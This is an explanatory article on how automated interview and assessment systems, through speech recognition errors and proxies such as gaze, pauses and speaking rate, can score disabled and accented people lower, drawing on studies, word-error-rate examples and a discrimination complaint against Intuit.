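# How AI scores for enthusiasm and competence can measure disability and accent

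## What do automated assessments claim to measure, and from what?

Automated assessments are computer systems that turn a person's speech, wording, facial expression or timing into a score for a quality such as communication skill, confidence or engagement. Employers use them mostly to sort job applicants, and some also use them to rate staff. Schools, universities and immigration authorities use related systems on students and test-takers. All these systems infer such qualities from outward signs, because a camera or microphone cannot record confidence directly. Disability and accent change many of the same signs, so a person who speaks slowly because of a neurological condition can get a low score for confidence without being any less confident.

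### Systems in use

In an automated video interview, an applicant records answers to preset questions, usually with no interviewer present, and software scores the recording. Some employers ask for only audio. A newer product is the AI interviewer, a conversational system that asks questions and follow-ups by chat, voice or video. SHRM, the US human resources association, reported in *The Rise of the AI Interviewers* (July 2026) that employers have adopted these systems most where recruiters face hundreds or thousands of applicants at once, as in frontline and campus hiring. One vendor told SHRM it recommends a plain phone call for machinists, truck drivers and nurses, because a busy nurse is less likely to click through to a video interview.

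An AI interviewer can affect what an applicant gets to say without scoring the answers. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated all the interviews and made the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer.

Similar technology is used outside hiring. Call centres use software to rate their agents' calls for qualities such as empathy or energy. Automated speaking tests score recorded speech for pronunciation and fluency, and the results can count towards a university place or a visa. Student engagement detectors use a webcam to estimate whether a student is paying attention, typically from gaze, head position and facial expression.

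No single figure reliably shows how many employers use AI interviews. The highest recent estimate comes from Greenhouse, which sells hiring software. Its poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries found that 52% of employers were already using structured AI interviews, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). Other surveys have found lower rates. When SHRM asked 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025, only 27% reported using AI anywhere in recruiting, including for tasks like parsing résumés and scheduling. A year's growth and a different set of countries might explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

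The most reliable figure covers a narrower group, British employers of graduates and school leavers. ISE's *Student Recruitment Survey 2025* (2025) asked them about each step of their selection process in 2024/25. Of 124 organisations, 52% used recorded video interviews, which matches Greenhouse's number only by coincidence. Of the employers that used them, 73% left the judging entirely to people, 21% combined people with a system, 3% relied on AI alone and 3% on preset automatic rules. Software therefore judged recorded interviews, alone or alongside people, at roughly one in seven of the employers surveyed. The share has probably risen since.

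### From a recorded answer to a decision

The most detailed public account of a commercial system comes from a field experiment reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026). Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised real technology jobs in the United States, drew more than 3,000 applicants, and sent many of them to an interview platform that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used at the time.

An applicant on this platform sees a question, for instance about a time they set themselves a goal that was hard to reach. They have a minute to practise and up to two minutes to answer. The recording then goes through three stages:

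1. Automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text, produces a transcript. Its mistakes travel onward with everything else.
2. A language model converts the transcript into features, which are numbers that describe the content of the answer.
3. A scoring model converts the features into ratings from 0 to 5, one for communication and one for whichever competency the question targets, here drive. The developers trained this model on more than 125,000 interviews, each of which two or three expert evaluators had rated.

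The final score is the average of the ratings over all five questions. The system does not use tone of voice, face or body language. How an applicant speaks can still affect the score, because it affects what ends up in the transcript.

Other systems measure a person's manner directly. For *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (2021), Hickman, Bosch and colleagues built a research system that analyzes words, sound and video. The verbal features include the word count and the share of words longer than six letters. The paralinguistic features, which are properties of speech other than its words, are pitch, loudness, small irregularities in the voice, and the length of voiced stretches and of silences. The visual features are head position and the activity of 19 facial movements. Free or commercial software extracts all of these automatically, so a developer can add another feature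 with little extra work.

Commercial products once analyzed applicants' faces as well. In 2019, Brookings' *For some employment algorithms, disability discrimination by default* reported that HireVue, a large interview vendor, was scoring gestures, posture, tone and cadence, and that its chief psychologist had said facial actions could make up 29% of an applicant's score. HireVue has since dropped facial analysis, but researchers still use it. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) tries to infer applicants' honesty from facial expressions and head movements, using recordings from a Taiwanese interview platform.

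Live voice agents also measure silence, because they need a rule for when a speaker has finished. The interviewer in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), which collected people's experiences for research, not hiring, treated any silence longer than four seconds as the end of an answer. Under that rule, a speaker who stutters and blocks for five seconds mid-sentence is cut off, and the rest of the sentence is lost before any scoring begins.

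Automated assessments usually go to a person. In one of the hiring experiments in *Better Together* (2025), recruiters received an AI-written report on the interview, the résumé and a separate résumé score. An employer can also rank applicants by score and read from the top, or consider only those above a cut-off. Avery and colleagues compared shortlists drawn from the same pool of interviews. Shortlists based on the AI's scores had over 10 percentage points more women than those based on professional recruiters' scores, and over 7 points more applicants from underrepresented racial minorities. Automated scoring can therefore help some groups that human interviewers mark down, but these figures on sex and race don't show whether it helps disabled applicants.

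### Constructs, proxies and labels

Suppose an employer wants confident salespeople and buys software that infers confidence from speaking rate. Psychologists call confidence the **construct**, the trait that an assessment is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly. Speaking rate is the **proxy**, a measurable stand-in for the construct.

Hickman and colleagues cite research that gives the choice of proxy some support. People who described themselves as emotionally stable spoke faster and paused less, and a higher speech rate influenced interviewers' judgments of how extraverted, stable and open a speaker was. Only the first finding is about speakers' own traits, so a proxy could predict interviewers' judgments well and still be a poor measure of personality.

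To work out how much weight to give speaking rate, a developer needs examples that each have a **label**, the human rating or outcome that a scoring model is trained to predict. Here, the label might be the confidence rating that an evaluator gave after watching each recording. The model is trained on the evaluator's opinion of the speaker's confidence, with no direct measure of the confidence itself.

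There are two common ways to check the finished score. **Convergent validity** is its correlation with another measure of the same construct, often human ratings, such as whether interviewers also find the people the software scores as confident to be confident. **Criterion validity** is its correlation with an outcome that matters, such as first-year sales. A score can have convergent validity without criterion validity. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that an AI interview can run fluently and still reward a communication style unrelated to job performance.

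Avery and colleagues offer some of the better evidence on criterion validity. They looked up their applicants on LinkedIn a year later to see who had a new job, who had left unemployment and who held a senior post. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as predictive of these outcomes as recruiters' scores. This counts in favour of automated scoring, but the outcomes measure success in getting hired, which depends on other interviewers' impressions, rather than how well people do the work.

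Speaking rate becomes a less accurate measure of confidence when something else also affects it. In an invented example, confident applicants average 160 words a minute and hesitant ones 140, while dysarthria, a weakness or poor coordination of the muscles used in speech, lowers the rate by 50. A confident applicant with dysarthria then speaks at 110 words a minute and scores well below a typical hesitant applicant without it. The employer wants to measure the 20-word difference due to confidence, but the larger 50-word difference due to dysarthria is **construct-irrelevant variance**, a difference in scores caused by something other than the construct being measured.

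Unlike random noise, construct-irrelevant variance of this kind recurs each time an applicant is assessed. When Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* tested two recruitment platforms in early 2026, identical CVs received different scores on different attempts. That sort of error is unfair to applicants who score low by chance, but they may score higher on the next attempt. An applicant with dysarthria, however, will speak slowly again when retaking the interview, and a second employer with similar software will get a similar result.

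**Specification failure** occurs when a system does well on the objective it was given, but that objective is not what its makers wanted. For example, software meant to measure confidence might accurately predict evaluators' confidence ratings and, by doing so, rank a confident but slow speaker last.

### Proxies that also carry information about disability

Discrimination lawyers also use the word "proxy". In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) distinguishes the target (T), which a system is supposed to predict, from the trait it actually uses (P) and a suspect trait (S), such as race or sex, whose use the law restricts. In the running example, T is confidence, P is speaking rate and S is disability. A psychologist wants to know how well P stands in for T, while Hellman asks when P also counts as a proxy for S.

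Some proxies raise only the psychologist's question of whether they measure a trait accurately. For example, an employer might infer confidence from whether an applicant picks the harder of two sample tasks. This could be wrong about many people, but its errors have no obvious connection with a speech impairment. Errors in inferring confidence from speaking rate do, because speaking rate reflects both the speaker's confidence and how their muscles work, and the two can't be separated from a single number.

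Hellman sorts existing accounts of what makes something a proxy into three families. On a statistical account, a trait P is a proxy for another trait S if P predicts an outcome T only because it correlates with S. The standard example is a life insurer whose algorithm uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. On a historical account, P is a proxy if past discrimination explains its link with S, as with postcodes and race in American lending. On an intentional account, which Hellman finds in US constitutional law, P is a proxy only if somebody chose it because of its link with S.

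None of the three seems to cover speaking rate. It would still predict confidence among people with no speech condition. People with dysarthria speak slowly because of muscle weakness, not historical injustice. A vendor who includes speaking rate is very unlikely to be trying to exclude disabled people.

Hellman's own view is less restrictive. Hellman argues that all three accounts describe ways people use the word "proxy", and that we can't choose among them as descriptions. In the sense that matters, calling P a proxy for S means holding that decisions based on P should face the same demand for justification as decisions based on S. Whether they should depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects S. Hellman sets aside the case where P is a constituent part of S, since acting on P is then acting on S. This case fits dysarthria fairly well, because slow, effortful speech is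 part of the condition. The argument is weaker for someone who speaks slowly in a second language, where the slowness is a side effect.

Proxies are only one cause of this harm. For *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*, Sheard (2025) interviewed Australian recruiters, career consultants and AI developers and identified six causes, including unrepresentative training data and a failure to provide adjustments for disabled applicants. An employer could remove speaking rate from the model and leave the other causes in place.

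### Disability and accent

The Americans with Disabilities Act, the main US statute, covers physical and mental impairments that substantially limit a major life activity, such as speaking, hearing or communicating. This includes many conditions an interviewer would not notice. A stutter or facial paralysis is often apparent in a recording, but autism, depression, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and partial hearing loss often are not, though each can affect pausing, eye contact, intonation or the length of an answer. Parkinson's disease can make a person's voice more monotone and face less expressive before a doctor has diagnosed it. Many other disabilities don't affect speech or expression, and there is no reason to expect those to lower this kind of score.

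Many applicants never tell an employer about a disability because they fear the consequences, don't think of themselves as disabled, or don't yet know they have one. The employer then has no record of the disability to compare with their scores. Sheard notes that employers typically hold less data on disabled employees than on others, and that this data is likely to be incomplete and of low quality.

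An accent can affect the score through the same signals as a disability, although it is not one. A person looking for a word in a second language pauses, as does a person with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, and the microphone records silence in both cases. An accent can also result from a disability, as with a deaf accent, the speech pattern of some deaf people who speak aloud. Everyone has an accent, but the people at risk are those whose accent was rare in the recordings that developers used to build the system.

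The law treats disability and accent differently. Accent usually comes under rules on race or national origin, while disability law adds a right to accommodation, meaning a change to a test or job that lets a disabled person show or use their ability. An employer who must offer a deaf applicant a written interview may not have to make a similar change for an applicant from Lagos whose accent causes the same software to transcribe their answers incorrectly.

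## How does a speech recognition error become a low score for communication?

In 2020 D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who speaks with a deaf accent, answered customers' tax questions by phone for Intuit, which makes TurboTax. Intuit's software transcribed staff calls and measured how closely each person followed the company's scripts. D.K. got a low score even though, according to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), she had kept to the script. After a meeting with her manager, she learned that the software didn't recognise some of her words because of her accent, and so marked her as departing from the script when she hadn't.

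Customers rated her well, and supervisors later praised her communication. When she raised the problem with the script score, they told her there was no way to measure it more accurately. Intuit moved her from answering customers by phone to answering them by chat.

Suppose an employee reads out a 200-word script perfectly, but the speech recognition software gets 60 of the words wrong. A word-by-word comparison would give 140 matches and a script adherence score of 70%, when the true figure is 100%. Intuit's software may have compared calls and scripts more loosely. But if an employee follows the script, their adherence score depends only on how well the software recognises their voice.

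### The interview for promotion

Intuit promoted D.K. in 2021 to a job in which she supported a team of about 400 tax associates. In spring 2024, with her manager's encouragement, she applied for the next job up, seasonal manager. Intuit asked her to complete an interview on HireVue's platform, with about a dozen video questions. Most covered management problems, such as how she would handle an employee who showed up late. The year before, she had told the chair of Intuit's accessibility team that she worried the interview step might exclude disabled applicants.

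Intuit turned her down in August. In September she received an email advising her to give "more concise and direct answers", to focus on "projecting confidence" and to "practice active listening".

Speech recognition may also have affected the interview by introducing errors into the questions D.K. read. She had asked for a human captioner so that she could read them. Intuit replied that HireVue's software had subtitles she could turn on. According to the *Complaint of Discrimination*, she found no such option and used Google Chrome's automatic captions instead, which made more mistakes, particularly with complicated words. An applicant who reads a garbled question may answer a slightly different one, and the answer will then look indirect or off the point even if the software transcribes it correctly. This could lower the applicant's communication score, though nobody has shown that it happened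 to D.K.

All of this is D.K.'s account, and both companies reject the complaint. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive, a trade news site, that the complaint rested on a wrong assumption about the technology, because "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

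Friedman's statement is plausible, because an employer can use a platform to record interviews and have people judge them, as most of the British employers in ISE's survey did. D.K.'s lawyers wrote only that HireVue's platform *can* score answers automatically. Their evidence that it did so in her case is the feedback email, which D.K. believed was automated because of its return address and generic language. If Friedman is right, the advice about active listening came from a person or from a standard text sent to many rejected applicants. In *I Should Not Have to Fight for Fair Treatment in the Workplace* (2025), D.K. blames both the system and "the people interpreting the HireVue results".

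The interview is therefore weak evidence about automated scoring. The script score is better evidence, because D.K. and her manager discussed its cause at the time, though Intuit has given no detailed account of its own. Bussing goes further than the record allows in *What's Up with AI and HR Tech Litigation?*, describing the interview transcripts as "a mess". The complaint quotes no transcript and argues only that one was likely to be inaccurate.

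D.K.'s lawyers filed the complaint in March 2025 with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination charges. By early December 2026, neither agency had announced a finding, and no settlement was public. Bussing expects a settlement but notes that outsiders can see little of agency proceedings.

D.K.'s federal charge may have become harder to pursue. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) describes an internal memo that gave EEOC staff until the end of September 2025 to close nearly all pending charges based solely on unintentional discrimination. D.K. also alleges that Intuit refused an accommodation and knowingly ignored the problem, so her charge should fall outside that instruction. The ACLU (2026) has also filed a complaint in California against another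 vendor, Criteria Corporation. That complaint is mainly about an emotional intelligence test, but it also raises the concern that Criteria's AI video interview tools may work less well for disabled applicants and people with accents.

### Word error rate

The usual measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the **word error rate (WER)**. A person first writes down exactly what the speaker said. A program then lines up the software's transcript with this reference and finds the smallest number of changes that separate the two:

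$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

S is the number of words the software replaced with other words (substitutions), D the number it left out (deletions), I the number it added (insertions), and N the number of words in the reference. Because added words count as errors, the rate can go above 100%.

Take an invented answer to a question about solving a customer's problem:

> A client paid tax twice on the same income. I checked both returns, found the duplicate form, explained the mistake to her in plain words, and got the refund approved.

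Software that recognises this speaker well might write "plane words" for "plain words" and get everything else right. Software that recognises the speaker badly might produce this:

> A climb tacks twice on the same in come I jacket boat returns phone the form a plane the steak to her in words and got the fun

| | Good transcript | Bad transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Words substituted | 1 | 9 |
| Words left out | 0 | 4 |
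| Words added | 0 | 2 |
| Words spoken | 30 | 30 |
| Word error rate | 3.3% | 50% |

The software added two words by splitting "income" and "explained" into two words each. A current recogniser would probably make mistakes that read more fluently, but the arithmetic would be the same.

### How lost words become a low rating

A viewer who could follow the speaker would learn from the recording that the applicant found the cause of a problem, explained it to a client and got the money back. The bad transcript doesn't mention the client, the explanation or the refund. Little of the evidence remains beyond the words "returns", "form" and "got".

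A system that scores only text relies entirely on the transcript. Pulitzer Center's *Are AI Hiring Tools Racist and Ableist?* (2023) describes one common design, in which software compares an applicant's transcript with interviews of current employees whom the employer considers successful. Those employees' transcripts would presumably contain words like "explained" and "refund", which are missing from the bad transcript. More elaborate scorers, including the one that Avery and colleagues studied, convert the whole text into numbers that represent its meaning. A single wrong word affects these scorers less, but a transcript as bad as this one has little meaning left to represent.

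The rating for communication is likely to suffer most. A rating for tax knowledge might still be accurate if the transcript captures a few technical terms, but a rating for communication depends on whether the sentences make sense. Most speakers in a developer's training data probably had fairly good transcripts, so an incoherent transcript usually meant an incoherent answer. When the software can't transcribe a speaker, an incoherent transcript shows only that the software failed. The scoring model can't distinguish these cases unless the developer gives it more information, such as the recogniser's estimate of how reliable the transcript is.

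Two transcripts with the same error rate can also lose very different amounts of information, because the formula counts every word equally. The invented answer contains "the" four times. If the software drops all four, the error rate is 4 in 30, or 13%, and the reader loses nothing. If it garbles "client", "explained", "refund" and "approved", the rate is still 13%, but most of the evidence of competence is gone. Names and technical terms are often the rarest and most informative words in an answer, so a vendor's overall error rate could understate the harm.

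### Measured error rates

Alsayegh and Masood (2026), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services on 732 recorded utterances from eight people with dysarthria, or slurred speech. Their dysarthria was caused by cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. For mild dysarthria, the leading services had error rates of around 1 to 2%, about as good as for typical speech. For severe dysarthria, every service had an error rate above 51%.

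Four of the eight services were multimodal language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models take in audio directly and can in principle use context to guess an unclear word. With default settings, they did no better than ordinary speech recognition on severely dysarthric speech. These results don't cover the newer models released since.

The good result for mild dysarthria comes from only two speakers, who wore head-mounted microphones in low-noise conditions. An applicant at home with a laptop would probably get a worse transcript. The recordings are also from a public research collection, so some developers may have trained on them, which would make the services look better than they are. These problems cast less doubt on the poor result for the severe group, because accounting for them would mostly raise its error rate.

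Stuttering causes a different kind of mistake. A recogniser tends to treat each repeated syllable as a separate word, so "different", said with several repeated syllables, can come out as a string of unrelated words. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STEAMROLLER*, tested three free models on English recordings from a collection covering 48 people who stutter. The error rates were 22% for Whisper-base, 27% for data2vec and 36% for wav2vec2. A fourth model, tested on a separate set of Mandarin recordings, reached 42%. These models are all small or fairly old, so a current commercial service would probably make fewer errors. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić, 2026) reports that a study by Lea and colleagues (2023) found rates of up to 49% for people with severe stutters.

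The evidence on cognitive impairment is more mixed. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues ran two versions of Whisper on recordings of 83 older adults reading commands to Amazon's Alexa (*Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, 2026). Error rates were about 14 percentage points higher for people with dementia than for those with normal cognition, and the larger version of Whisper narrowed the gap. Whisper made no more errors on people with mild cognitive impairment, who are more likely than people with dementia to be applying for jobs, than on the comparison group. That is encouraging, but reading out a short command is much easier than talking for two minutes about a past achievement. Errors were also more common when a voice was quieter or its loudness less steady, and both occur in people without cognitive impairment.

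The main figure for deaf speakers comes from a 2024 article in the medical journal *The Laryngoscope*, which D.K.'s lawyers cite. In it, Zhao and colleagues tested several speech recognition systems. According to the ACLU's summary, the systems did ten times worse for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers and got half the words wrong on average. This implies an error rate of roughly 50% for these speakers and 5% for the comparison group.

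An average like this is a poor guide to any one person, because deaf speakers differ in how easily strangers can understand them. D.K. had dealt with customers by phone and received good ratings, so software may have transcribed her better than average. But people can ask a caller to repeat something and can get used to a voice within a minute or two, so good ratings from customers may not mean that software transcribed her well.

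Accents usually cause smaller errors, but they affect many more applicants. *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection* (Hickman, Langer and colleagues, 2025) compared how accurately different services transcribed two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. The commercial services were significantly biased in nearly every comparison, including the one between people who spoke English as a second language and those who did not. The size of the gap varied by service, so an employer's choice of vendor matters.

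Speech recognition also makes more errors with some native speakers. Koenecke and colleagues found in 2020 that major services made nearly twice as many errors on African American Vernacular English as on Standard American English, according to Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić. D.K.'s lawyers make a similar argument about Indigenous varieties of English, so they allege discrimination by race as well as disability. Some people have both a stutter and an unfamiliar accent, and studies that measure these separately will miss their combined effect.

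Word error rate also does not count words lost when a system mistakes a long pause for the end of an answer. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) note that this can happen to people who pause for cognitive reasons. If the system saves only the audio up to the pause, a perfect transcript of that audio has an error rate of zero, even if half the answer is missing.

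### Biased transcripts without biased scores

Hickman and colleagues found that, among the groups they studied, those with worse transcripts did not get worse scores.

The researchers transcribed the interviews in five ways, one by hand and four with software, then trained and tested scoring models on each set of transcripts for several constructs. If transcription errors were distorting the scores, the models' scores should have tracked the observed ratings less closely for the group with the worse transcripts, and the gap between the groups' average scores should have moved away from the gap in the ratings. Neither happened to a meaningful extent when groups were compared by first language, race or sex.

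This study's results on scores don't support a claim of hiring discrimination, although Lin and colleagues cite it as an example because of the difference in transcription.

Repetition helps explain why errors might not affect a score. Suppose that software has a 50% chance of getting each word wrong, independently of the others. If an applicant says "refund" three times, the chance that the software gets it right at least once is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Interview answers often repeat words in this way. A model that adds up evidence from hundreds of words can also work when many of them are missing. Because Hickman and colleagues trained each model on the same type of transcript that it later scored, the model could also learn to rely on words that the software usually gets right.

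Speech recognition is more likely to get a phrase wrong than a single word. On the same assumption, a three-word phrase that the applicant says once comes through intact 86% of the time at an error rate of 5%, 51% of the time at 20%, and only 12.5% of the time at 50%. These figures are rough because real errors come in clusters, but they suggest that high error rates do disproportionate damage, as whole statements such as "got the refund approved" disappear.

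The finding that scores held up is good evidence about moderate errors in second-language speech, but much weaker evidence about applicants who are deaf or have severe dysarthria. Hickman and colleagues report no comparisons by disability, and the error rates for these applicants can be high enough to remove most of the content of their answers. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with disabled speakers, ideally scoring both hand-made and automatic transcripts of the same answers. Any rise in score with the hand-made transcript would then be the effect of recognition errors alone.

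### Would better recognition solve the problem?

More accurate speech recognition would solve part of the problem. An accurate transcript would have prevented D.K.'s low script score, and the results for mild dysarthria suggest that some speakers could already get one. Software that adapts to one person's voice can lower error rates further, but employers seldom have recordings of an applicant in advance. Even an entirely accurate transcript can reflect a disability in ways that affect the score.

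A person who stutters might say, "I ch- ch- checked both, um, both returns". A verbatim transcript keeps the fragments, the filler and the repeated word. A scoring model that associates fillers and repetition with poor communication will then give the answer a lower score. The person would receive the same advice as D.K., to be more concise and direct, even though the transcript was accurate.

A time limit has a similar effect. Of the two invented speakers in the previous section, one speaks at 160 words a minute and the other, who has dysarthria, speaks at 110. In a two-minute answer, the first can say 320 words and the second 220. Even with a perfect transcript, the model has almost a third fewer words to score from the slower speaker.

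The alternative is a cleaned transcript, which reads "I checked both returns". Xu and colleagues built a system that produces cleaned transcripts using several copies of a language model. Some generate repairs to the transcript, and another checks whether the result is good enough to stop. In one example, the system changes "I never lost a pa- pa- passenger" to "I never lost a passenger". Across all four recognisers, the average error rate fell from 32% to 19%. For the English recordings, a measure of how closely the text matched the intended meaning rose from 0.81 to 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match.

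For most jobs a cleaned transcript is probably fairer, since an employer who wants to know whether someone can resolve a customer's tax problem doesn't need the repetitions. But the language model has to guess what the speaker meant, and a wrong guess reads as smoothly as a right one. The model might also improve a muddled answer from someone who doesn't stutter, in which case the employer is partly scoring the model. Xu and colleagues interviewed 16 people who stutter, and a third of them wanted to compare the original with the repaired version. An interview platform could offer applicants the same check before scoring them.

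Error rates also depend on whether transcripts keep disfluencies. If each fragment counts as a word, the verbatim version of the sentence about tax returns has eight words and the cleaned version has four. A faithful verbatim transcript scored against the cleaned version has four added words, for an error rate of 100%, while the cleaned transcript scored against the verbatim version has four missing words, for an error rate of 50%. Published error rates for stuttered speech are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers used the same kind of reference transcript, and a low rate may mean only that the software and the reference treat repetitions the same way.

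Recognisers can also invent text. Many current ones generate a likely next word from the audio and the words so far, much as language models do. During a long pause, the audio does little to narrow the choice, and the software may write a fluent sentence that nobody spoke. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found whole invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the Whisper transcripts examined. These were more common for people whose speech had longer silences, as often happens with aphasia.

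Alsayegh and Masood found that GPT-4o sometimes transcribed severely slurred speech in a language other than the speaker's. When they instructed it to transcribe word for word, its error rate on severe dysarthria fell from 60% to 53%, mainly because it stopped switching languages. Similar instructions did not consistently help Google's Gemini models and sometimes made them worse. Two vendors using the same model could therefore get noticeably different transcripts of the same applicant, depending on a line of instructions that neither the applicant nor the employer is likely to see.

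Invented text can do more harm than its share of the error rate suggests. Suppose the applicant in the tax example pauses for several seconds before "and got the refund approved", and the software fills the gap with "I left because of an argument with my manager". Those nine added words give an otherwise perfect transcript an error rate of 30%, well below the 50% of the bad transcript. A recruiter who saw "jacket boat returns" would suspect the software, but the sentence about the argument looks like something the applicant said, and a language model cleaning up the transcript would have no obvious reason to remove it.

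## Which signs of enthusiasm and competence change with disability or accent?

A transcript leaves out how an applicant looked and sounded. Some automated assessments measure those things directly, and people who rate interviews react to them even when they aren't asked to. *Perceptions of autistic and non-autistic adults in employment interviews* (Norris, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1978 experiment in which McGovern and Tinsley instructed a job candidate to make little eye contact, smile and gesture less, hesitate, and speak in a flat voice. McGovern and Tinsley concluded that employers would be more likely to reject someone who behaved this way. A disability can cause each of these behaviours.

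### Seven signals

The table lists traits that people commonly infer from each signal, and conditions that can change the signal without changing the trait.

| Signal | Traits people infer | Conditions that can alter the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Attention, honesty, confidence | Autism, ADHD, depression, stuttering, blindness, deafness |
| Facial movement | Enthusiasm, warmth | Parkinson's disease, facial paralysis, autism, depression, blindness |
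| Pitch variation | Enthusiasm, energy | Parkinson's disease, autism, depression, deafness |
| Speaking rate | Confidence, competence | Stuttering, Parkinson's disease, depression, ADHD, deafness |
| Pauses | Fluency, preparation | Stuttering, Parkinson's disease, depression, autism |
| Delay before answering | Knowledge, quick thinking | Deafness, autism, depression, stuttering |
| Fidgeting | Nervousness, lack of focus | ADHD, autism, Parkinson's disease |

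Gaze is probably the hardest of these to interpret. Some autistic people find eye contact painful or distracting, and look away to think. People who stutter often look away during a block. A deaf applicant may be watching captions or an interpreter, and a blind applicant may not know exactly where the camera is. A gaze detector could give all of them the same low score as an applicant who has lost interest.

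Parkinson's disease makes muscles stiff and slow, so a person can be amused and barely smile, or be keen on a job and describe it in a quiet monotone. Facial paralysis can also reduce expression while leaving the voice unchanged. Deaf people who sign use their faces more than most speakers do, partly for grammar. In American Sign Language, lowered eyebrows mark a question that asks who, what or where, so software that treats lowered eyebrows as anger will misread these questions.

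Delay before answering matters most in a live interview. Suppose an AI interviewer finishes a question, the captions finish three seconds later, and a deaf applicant starts to speak one second after that. The system records a four-second delay, even though the applicant answered within a second of reading the question. Speaking a second language can also lengthen the delay.

People who fidget may be concentrating or calm, though fidgeting is usually taken as a sign of distraction or nerves. Many people with ADHD fidget because it helps them concentrate, and many autistic people make repetitive movements to stay calm. A Parkinson's tremor often gets worse under stress, but it also occurs when the person is calm.

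Depression fits the table less well because loss of interest is one of its main symptoms. A depressed applicant who sounds unenthusiastic may really be unenthusiastic that week. The signal would then reflect the applicant's enthusiasm accurately, but it could still be a poor guide to how well they would do the job, particularly after treatment.

A developer can't correct for all this by adding a fixed number of points for each diagnosis, because people with the same condition differ. Some autistic people speak with little variation in pitch and others with an unusual amount. *The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview* (Lim and colleagues) found no significant differences in eye contact, repetitive movement or emotional expression, as coded from videos of 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic witnesses. A study of that size could miss a moderate difference, but the result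 is a reason to treat the table as a list of possibilities.

### Autistic people on video and on paper

Researchers have studied autism more than the other conditions, often by showing some raters a video and others only a transcript. If autistic people get lower ratings from the video but not from the transcript, the raters are reacting to their manner.

For *Neurotypical Peers are Less Willing to Interact with Those with Autism* (2017), Sasson, Faso and colleagues filmed 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults in a mock audition for a television show. They made five versions of the first ten seconds of each audition: video with sound, silent video, sound alone, a still image and a transcript. Each of 214 students rated all 40 people in one version, without knowing that the study was about autism. The students used a scale from 0 to 3 to rate traits such as awkwardness and intelligence, as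 well as their own willingness to spend time with the person.

The autistic group averaged 1.46 and the other group 1.76. Autistic people got lower ratings in every version except the transcript, even when raters saw only a still image. The largest difference by far was in awkwardness. The groups did not differ significantly on intelligence or trustworthiness.

Sasson and colleagues conclude that style, not substance, drives the negative impressions. Their transcripts are fairly weak evidence that substance doesn't drive them. Ten seconds of speech is about 25 words, which gives a reader very little substance to judge. The transcript ratings also still showed a small gap of about 0.3 standard deviations, and with only 40 people the researchers could not distinguish it from chance.

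In an experiment by Whelpley and May, described by Summerlin (2023) in *Evidence of Bias in Job Interviews*, 15 autistic and 15 non-autistic students each gave a five-minute speech as if applying for their dream job. The 151 raters who watched videos of the speeches considered the autistic candidates equally qualified but less confident, less enthusiastic and far more awkward, and were less willing to hire them. The 158 raters who read transcripts preferred the autistic candidates and were more willing to hire them.

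The transcript readers even rated the autistic candidates as more attractive, though they couldn't see anyone. Their general opinion of each candidate presumably affected every rating they gave. This is a problem for anyone who uses such ratings as labels, because an "enthusiasm" rating may mostly reflect whether the rater liked the person.

Norris and colleagues used complete mock interviews with 14 autistic and 18 non-autistic adults. In their first study, 90 members of the public each watched one interview. On a seven-point scale, these raters gave the autistic candidates 3.67 for natural eye contact and the non-autistic candidates 4.65. They also rated the autistic candidates as more monotonous, less composed and less focused. Their ratings of how clear or coherent the candidates' speech was did not differ significantly between the two groups.

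For the second study, the researchers recruited another 90 raters, nearly all with some experience of interviewing. Each rated one person from a video and another from a transcript, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Rating | Non-autistic | Autistic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, from transcript | 1.64 | 1.29 | 0.35 |
| Confidence, from video | 2.25 | 1.54 | 0.71 |
| Communication, from transcript | 1.57 | 1.17 | 0.40 |
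| Communication, from video | 2.36 | 1.40 | 0.96 |

Video roughly doubled both gaps by raising the ratings of non-autistic candidates, while those of autistic candidates hardly changed. In the audition experiment, video instead lowered the autistic group's ratings and left the others' about the same. Both patterns put autistic applicants at a greater disadvantage when an employer ranks applicants against each other.

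Between two fifths and a half of the gap was already there in the transcripts. Maras and colleagues (2020), in *Ameliorating the disadvantage for autistic job seekers*, got a similar result when employers read only transcripts of interviews lasting 5 to 30 minutes. The employers rated the autistic interviewees lower on confidence, communication skills and likeability. The two results are not independent, because Norris and colleagues took their videos from the same set of interviews.

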